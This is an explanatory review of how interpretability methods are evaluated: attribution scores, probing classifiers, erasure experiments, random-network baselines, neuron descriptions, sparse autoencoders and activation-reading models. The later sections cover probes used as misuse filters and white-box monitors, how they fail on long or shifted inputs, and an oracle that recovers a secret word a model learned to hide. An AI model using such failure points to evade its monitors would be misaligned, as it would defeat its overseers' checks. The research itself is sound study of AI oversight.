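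By one definition, a statistic has an *interpretation* if it clearly corresponds to a question people ask. The error rate has one because it indicates how often the model will be wrong. So does a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to a case that would change the output. Attributions are supposed to show which inputs are important, but different methods produce very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Breiman had the same difficulty with his own importance score.

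This argument shows that "importance" is ambiguous, but not that every attribution is meaningless. An interventional SHAP value is defined exactly as the average change in output when an input is added, taken over all the orders in which inputs could be added. It is less clear who needs to know that average. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses race, and there are more direct ways to answer both questions.

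Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can help. People choose between the mean and the median by learning what each one measures, not by scoring both on a collection of typical distributions. They learn, for example, that a few billionaires raise the mean income but barely move the median, and they choose the statistic that suits their question. A benchmark like ROAR can show how a method behaves, as a simulation can, but users can't learn from a high score what the method's numbers mean.

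Bordt and colleagues expect even correct explanations to be misread, since scientists have misread p-values for decades. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but people often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. SHAP values are more complicated than p-values, and few users have had any training in them. Bordt and colleagues also think the field's goals, such as trust, are too broad for any single statistic to meet, and they give LIME as an example.

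### What people use now

Practitioners still use LIME and SHAP despite the criticism. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) is based on interviews with 15 experts in language technology. Eight mentioned methods based on SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, but only four of the 15 said the methods they used met their goals.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), of whom 24 had used feature attribution. When asked how they chose a method, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity and 10 cited rigorous research. Eight either had not checked whether the explanation was faithful or had assumed it was. Still, 15 said explanations had helped them significantly, and another 11 said moderately. The samples are small, and people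 who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. An explanation can also help without being accurate, for instance by making a programmer look at the data again.

Researchers still often test explanations by whether they match what a person expects. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adapted SHAP to a language model that writes and summarises code, and asked 37 practitioners, among other things, whether the attributions matched their own understanding. An accurate attribution would do badly on that question if the model solved the task in a way no programmer would.

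Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's agreement with human readers, 88%, was measured on only 25 sampled answers. Deep learning also produced methods before theory, and some researchers would cite that to defend the pattern. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clearly measurable because predictions kept getting better, whereas explanation has no such measure.

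In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the smaller proposal of a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. They want researchers to report the assumptions behind their attributions, including how they defined v, what they compared the case with, and how they altered the inputs. A reader could then see why one analyst credits x₂ with ¼ and another with nothing.

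## Probing classifiers: accuracy offered as evidence of what a network represents

LIME and SHAP need only to change a model's inputs and record its outputs, while probing requires access to what the model computes in between. A neural network processes a sentence or a photograph in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations or a representation. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations, leaving the network unchanged, to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe is accurate on held-out examples, researchers have usually concluded that the network represents the property.

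### From thermometer to benchmark

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a probe to every layer of several image classifiers. The probe for layer k is

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(Whₖ + b)

where hₖ holds the layer's activations for one image, W and b are the numbers the researcher fits, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. Halfway through the network the error was about 77%, and at the last layer they probed it was 31%.

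Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract an answer from a layer, which is different from how much information the layer contains. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the lower probe error in deeper layers cannot mean that they contain more information. In their example, a photograph of a lion would help a person escape in time, while a printout of raw computer code for the same lion would not.

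Alain and Bengio probed for the labels the network had learned to predict, but noted that a probe could look for anything. Language researchers were already probing for other properties, and Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues made the practice systematic in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). They wrote ten tests for sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. In one test the probe had to identify the tense of the main verb, and in another it had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Each test had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. In the tense test, no target verb form appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising verbs.

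Conneau and colleagues wrote that if the tense classifier succeeds, the encoder "is storing readable tense information". They released the data and hoped it would become "a standard benchmarking tool". Probing now had public data and an agreed score, much as speech recognition had under Wayne. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a growing body of work that went further, using probes to pinpoint the information a model relies on.

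### Untrained networks do well too

Conneau and colleagues also tested encoders with random weights. These are some of their accuracies for one design of encoder, in per cent.

| Property | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
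| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| One word replaced by another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training the encoder added 0.3 points on tense. Its inputs were word vectors, lists of numbers that another program had learned from a large body of text, and these already carried information about tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a plain average of the word vectors did almost as well as any encoder. Alain and Bengio had seen something similar with handwritten digits, where passing the images through random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

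In the table, the trained encoder is 77 points better than guessing on sentence structure but 10 points better than the untrained encoder, so only those 10 points can be credited to what the encoder learned.

A high score can also reflect errors in the labels. An encoder trained to produce parse trees scored 90.9% on tense, above the 85.0% ceiling that Conneau and colleagues had estimated by checking the labels by hand. The labels and the encoder's training data both came from an automatic parser, so the encoder had apparently learned the parser's mistakes.

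### What the probe learns by itself

Given enough capacity and data, a probe can learn almost any property from activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much of the work a probe might be doing. They studied ELMo, a language model, and asked probes to choose among 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 12 and "ran" always tag 3. ELMo cannot have learned this arbitrary dictionary, so the probe has to memorise it. They defined

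selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise most of the answers to a meaningless one. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored slightly higher with arbitrary answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). A held-out test does not reveal this memorisation, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, and an answer memorised for each word works equally well on both. Dropout, the usual way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably help.

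Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier from the first layer because word identity is easier to extract there.

That explanation also counts against their measure. If selectivity falls when word identity is easy to extract, then selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. The probe had the lowest selectivity of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the best. Low selectivity is a useful warning, but it is hard to say what the difference between the two accuracies estimates.

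Control tasks remain standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends them. They work best when designed to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting them will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

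### Encoded but not needed

Even when a probe is selective, its accuracy does not show that the network needs the property for its task. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built a training set of 69,652 sentence pairs, all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. Probes of the network trained on these pairs still identified tense in ordinary sentences 82.79% of the time, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

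Again, much of this information came from the word vectors. When networks started training with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. But it stayed above the 50% expected from guessing, and holding tense constant during training still made little difference.

The control was imperfect because the rule for picking out past-tense sentences agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89.37% of the time. To avoid this problem, the researchers used an artificial language. The networks compared strings of letters, and one string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect the c much more often than chance, although less well in networks with smaller representations.

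So a network can retain a property that was useless in its training. This does not show that networks trained on ordinary text don't use tense. To find out whether they do, researchers have to remove the information about tense from the network's representations and see what changes.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and then deleted the direction it used. If the probe's weights form a vector w of length 1, the altered activations are

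h′ = h − (w·h)w

and the probe can get nothing from them. The researchers trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they let BERT predict words from the altered activations. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while random deletion cut it to 56.47%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases 85.12% of the time, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.21% compared with 94.00% before. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how much BERT's accuracy fell when that property was removed. Six properties is a small sample, and the result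 for phrases depends on the set-up. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random deletion did.

An intervention of this kind supports a causal conclusion only if it removes the property and little else. Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions, to remove part-of-speech information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment and compares the original method with two that delete only one direction for each of the 45 tags.

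| Method of removing detailed parts of speech | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, original study | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Original method, repeated | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Mean projection | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| LEACE | 70.96% | 94.01% |

In the repeat, the original method failed its control because random deletion reduced accuracy more. The same happened with grammatical dependencies, but not with a coarser set of parts of speech. The gentler methods passed the control in all three cases. Their results support the conclusion that BERT's predictions depend on parts of speech, but the loss of accuracy shrinks from 82 points to 29 or 23.

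Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, point out that experiments that delete a property from a representation also assume that the property occupies a small part of it, that the deletion is complete, and that the change in behaviour reflects the property itself. Linear deletion methods can guarantee only that linear probes will fail to recover the property.

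Researchers have since begun to score the interventions. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures *completeness*, how fully an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity*, which here means how little it changes other properties. It combines them as 2CS/(C + S), so an intervention that changes nothing scores zero because it has no completeness, even though its selectivity is perfect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) ranks four methods by this score. However, it calculates selectivity from the outputs of further probes, so doubts about probes also apply to the score.

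### A random BERT and 300 film reviews

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers gave it 300 film reviews, averaged each review's activations in every layer, and reduced them to a set of summary variables. They then tested whether each variable correlated with the review's sentiment, positive or negative, and found correlations with p < 0.05 in many layers. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out reviews better than guessing.

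The number of tests mostly explains the correlations. Suppose 50 variables are tested in each of 12 layers, which makes 600 tests. Even if no real correlations exist, about 5% of the tests, or 30, will have p < 0.05 by chance. A multiple-comparison correction requires stronger evidence from each test. The simplest one divides the 0.05 threshold by 600. According to the paper, its weak correlations would probably disappear under such a correction.

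But a correction only guards against results that chance would produce. A probe can still succeed on a random network, because the activations can contain the information without any training. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can learn that some patterns go with "wonderful" and others with "dull". Sentiment is then decodable from the activations even though the network has not learned to represent it. To check whether a trained network has learned to represent sentiment, a researcher has to compare it with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps.

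The paper's appendix turns this comparison into a test. The researchers train the same probe on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Each of three experiments used 100 random networks. If 7 of the 100 match the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08.

With 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

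The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45), which was about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained network's final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations, so training does seem to have added some geographic information. An effect that large leaves no doubt that a difference exists, but the difference can still be small if the random networks all score nearly the same.

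BERT may still contain information about sentiment beyond the words themselves, even though it failed to beat 100 random networks. An average over a whole review is a crude summary, and later layers did show an upward trend. The test measures what a trained network adds to information a probe could get anyway, which is a demanding comparison for sentiment because individual words reveal so much.

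### Probes as detectors

Many people who train probes today make no claim about how the network works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas having a second language model read every request adds a lot.

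Predictive accuracy on new data is the right standard for this job, because the company wants to know which requests are dangerous. Most objections to probing do not apply, since it makes no difference whether Gemini uses the information the probe relies on or whether that information was already in the word vectors.

A probe must still be accurate on the requests it will receive in use. The Gemini probes failed on long inputs when their training examples were short. Training them on long inputs would have fixed this, but at more than ten times the training cost. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUC of only 0.630 on another set, even though the model was the same. A version that describes activations relative to fixed reference examples reached 0.753, but it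 did no better than the ordinary probe on a different monitoring task.

Some probes keep working when their inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up facts given in its prompt, such as who has which obligation. The researchers trained each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of competing facts. Under each change, the probe still spotted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, and in five when two changes were made at once. However, the researchers chose these changes, and someone trying to get past a misuse filter will look for one that breaks it.

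The rate of false alarms matters as well. Suppose that a probe catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it would be 99% accurate. But if only one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests the probe will catch 99 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 10,000 harmless requests.

A probe can also be the starting point for a causal experiment. In *Legible Failures*, when a probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested. Evidently, the models sometimes held usable information about the right answer even when they gave a wrong one, but only the intervention showed that this information could change their answers.

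## Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions scored by reconstruction and prediction

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for, such as verb tense or a request for help with a cyberattack. Two methods for finding out what a network contains without making that choice became popular in 2023. One uses a language model to describe what makes each neuron active. The other uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a layer's activations into simpler parts, which somebody then has to describe. Researchers judged both methods by how well they could predict or rebuild the activations.

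### One model describes a neuron, another predicts it

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is a number that changes from word to word as the network processes text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated working out what a neuron responds to. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model also made by OpenAI.

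Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picked the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 read these passages along with the activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then another copy of GPT-4, which had only the description, read some text and predicted the neuron's activation at each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the actual ones a:

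score = Cov(s, a) / (SD(s) × SD(a))

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means that they don't track it at all. The method grades a description by how well it predicts, as machine learning researchers grade other predictors.

Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the team described all 307,200 neurons, and over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. The team then looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, adjusting each combination to raise its score. The average for these combinations in layer 10 was 0.718. However, the network may not use a combination that was chosen because GPT-4 can describe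 it.

OpenAI also had a score based on intervention. The researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output probabilities changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy. They seem to have chosen the predictive score to save compute, not because they had overlooked the alternative.

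Even a perfect ablation score would show only that a description captures when the neuron is active, not what the activity does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or add one to a count of sentences. The description and both scores would be the same in either case. OpenAI also warns that high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar text because they are "simply describing a correlation".

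### Testing the most confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had an OpenAI score of at least 0.8. They tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description, and only on that text. They found that 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores were high, which left little room for a trend.

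The original score missed these errors because OpenAI scored each description on ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". To expose the mistake, one of the five random passages would have to contain "2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 1 in 2,000, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. A test on passages chosen to contain "2001" would reveal the error.

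Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it had during "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept. On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with number descriptions did somewhat better.

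However, another observational method picked out neurons with much larger effects. The researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words in the test sentences, without using descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So correlation can help identify causes when the researcher chooses the right text, but GPT-4's descriptions had lost most of the useful information.

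Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. They concluded that individual neurons are probably the wrong thing to describe. Many researchers already held that view and were looking for a better unit of analysis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. On this view, an activation vector x is a sum of a few feature directions fⱼ, each multiplied by a strength aⱼ:

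x = Σ aⱼfⱼ, with most aⱼ equal to zero

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the fⱼ and aⱼ from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns x into a long list of numbers z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Together, these directions form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training minimises

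‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for using many latents at once. Some designs drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of active latents. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in each activation vector, researchers might train a dictionary of 73,728 latents and let between 80 and 320 be active at a time.

This loss does not measure whether people can understand the latents, so researchers label them afterwards, usually with a version of OpenAI's method. The post *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used OpenAI's score, which had made neuron descriptions look better than they were, to argue that the learned directions were better than single neurons or random directions. One latent, described as the dollar sign, scored 0.38. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language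 Models* (2024) also reported that latents are much easier to interpret than neurons.

Researchers also report two measures of reconstruction. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that x̂ reproduces. *Loss recovered* is about the language model's own predictions. A researcher replaces the activations with their reconstructions, lets the model continue, and measures its error in predicting the next word. With L for the normal error, L_SAE for the error with reconstructions and L₀ for the error when the activations are set to zero,

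loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose the model's normal error is 3.0, zeroing a layer raises it to 10.0, and using the autoencoder's reconstructions instead raises it to 3.35. The autoencoder has recovered 6.65 of the 7 points lost by zeroing, or 95%, even though the model's error is more than a tenth higher than normal. The percentage is high because zeroing a whole layer increases the error so much.

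Loss recovered comes from an intervention, and it supports the claim that the reconstruction x̂ keeps most of what the later layers use. But it doesn't support claims about individual latents, because any other set of latents with the same sum x̂ would get the same score.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong parts

The training loss can be lower for a dictionary that doesn't match the network's own features. Suppose a network has one feature for "red" and another for "square", with directions at right angles, and text about a red square activates both with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An autoencoder with a single "red square" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, also reconstructs it perfectly, but the latent needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41 (assuming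 all decoder directions have length 1). If red squares are common and the dictionary has spare latents, training favours the "red square" latent, which a person reading its examples would find easy to interpret, even though the network represents the combination as two features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this kind of failure on artificial data with known features. They built each vector of 100 numbers from about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions, and gave four popular autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8).

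When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features (3 out of 3,200 in one case). The fourth, TopK, which allows exactly k active latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly those that appeared most often. The difference in recovery could not be detected from the reconstruction scores.

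TopK's success in the easier setting shows that sparse autoencoders can find the right features. But a researcher working on a real network has no list of true features to check against. Unlike the artificial features, those in a real network are also probably not independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make recovery harder.

Evidence from real networks also suggests that the dictionary depends on the researcher's choices. Lin and Liu's *Position* paper describes experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted latents from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one, but this could be because a small dictionary has no room for rare features. Stronger evidence is that features from the larger dictionary could themselves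 be broken down into combinations of simpler ones. If that result holds, the larger dictionary had not reached the network's basic units, and there may be no single correct size.

Lin and Liu say that researchers who attribute behaviour to a latent make four assumptions: the dictionary matches the network's own features, those features cannot be broken down further, each stands for one concept, and no important ones are missing. They think the work of Leask and colleagues shows that the first assumption fails. That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from a comparison of particular dictionaries, but anyone who claims that a latent is the network's own feature now seems to bear the burden of proof.

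### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied to autoencoders the test that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. They made several randomised versions of each of a set of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with a random number of similar size, and in others they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the other weights. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model random vectors in place of words, drawing a new vector each time a word appeared.

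Researchers trained autoencoders on the trained and randomised versions of each model, sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe them. To score each description, the language model used it to judge whether the right words had been marked in a set of passages. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. An earlier study of a one-layer model had also found that such scores differed between trained and random networks, so the overlap does not occur in every model.

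A random network can produce latents that can be described because its layers transform words but preserve information about them, as the experiments with probes on random networks also showed. One latent in a fully randomised network was most active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. The language model described this simple latent as responding to "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which made it sound like an abstract concept.

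Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained networks, while those in the randomised networks still responded to only one word or a few. They argue that the average score does not show this difference, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, with a trained network and a partly random autoencoder. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows some of their results, with the explained variance from one autoencoder design and the other two rows from another.

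| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

For the second row, the researchers picked the latent that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative product reviews, then trained a probe on it. Guessing would give 0.5. With 73,728 latents to choose from, almost any concept will match some of them by chance, so the score partly reflects the size of the dictionary.

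The third row comes from an intervention. To edit "Paris is in France", the researchers copied some latent values from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now put Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The random versions did worse than the trained one, but far better than one might expect from random parts. The procedure trains a mask to choose which latents to copy, and a flexible choice among tens of thousands of latents can make up for a poor dictionary. If a causal test includes a search for latents that work, passing it therefore doesn't establish that the latents are the right units.

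The paper's headline result, that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders, relies mainly on a third baseline, in which each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This baseline reached 0.79 on explained variance and up to 0.78 on editing, and its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained version. But the constraint left plenty of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 permits a turn of 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and turning one of them 37 degrees towards the other raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. The completely frozen baselines are better null models, and trained autoencoders did beat them on reconstruction and editing. The result still casts doubt on the standard scores, because a dictionary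 that had to stay close to random directions scored nearly as well as a trained one.

### Losing to simple baselines

By 2025 researchers had a shared benchmark for autoencoders, SAEBench, which includes the concept-detection and fact-editing tests. Other studies tested whether autoencoders did a useful job better than existing methods, and Korznikov and colleagues cite three of these among the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage for probes trained on latents over ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. AxBench (2025), by Wu and colleagues, tested methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it. Simple methods beat autoencoders at both, and prompting was the best way to steer a model. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that latents were worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful requests,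 and gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

Google DeepMind based its decision on a comparison of predictive performance, not on a causal test of whether the latents are real. A biologist would not reject a theory of the cell because a statistical model was better at predicting which patients fall ill. The comparison also favoured the ordinary probe, which learns from labelled examples of harmful requests, whereas the autoencoder learned its dictionary without labels.

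The contests are still relevant to the explanatory claim because it has testable consequences. If a network has its own feature for harmful intent and an autoencoder has found it, that one latent should detect harmful requests about as well as a probe does, and should keep working on unfamiliar ones. When it doesn't, either the network has no such single feature or the autoencoder missed it. We can't tell which from the contest, but either is a problem for someone hoping to read the network's concepts from a dictionary. AxBench's steering test also involves intervening on a model, but it compares how well methods control the model, not how well they describe it.

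The case against autoencoders has two parts. Comparisons on prediction tasks showed that they were often not the best tool, which seems to be why Google DeepMind changed its priorities. Experiments with known features, different dictionary sizes and random weights showed that the usual scores could not support claims about a network's own features. These experiments test the explanation more directly, and they would still matter if autoencoders had performed best on every prediction task.

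Researchers who still see value in autoencoders can accept much of this. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and they suggest that a new design should have to beat their baselines by a wide margin. The contests also did not measure how useful autoencoders are for generating hypotheses. There is good reason to use them for this, as long as somebody then tests the hypotheses, because an autoencoder may find something nobody was looking for, while a probe can only find what someone thought to label.

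### Models that put activations into words

The newest methods do without a dictionary and train a language model to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as whether the text is in French. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such an oracle is trained on questions with known answers. These cover hidden instructions, yes-or-no properties of the text, and the words before or after the activation. The oracle's developers then test it on quite different tasks, including finding a secret word that a model has learned to hide.

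Accuracy on such tests is stronger evidence than accuracy on more questions of the same kind, but an oracle can still guess the answer from the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can express it, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

A *natural language autoencoder* needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short English text. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises

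‖h − reconstructor(text)‖²

averaged over many activations. This is the reconstruction loss again, with English in place of the list of latents. For the three Claude models studied, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became nonsense while reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of the preceding text, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

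Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. At a party, "the man drinking wine" can pick out the right guest even if his glass contains juice. Similarly, a text could say something false about an activation and still let the reconstructor recover it.

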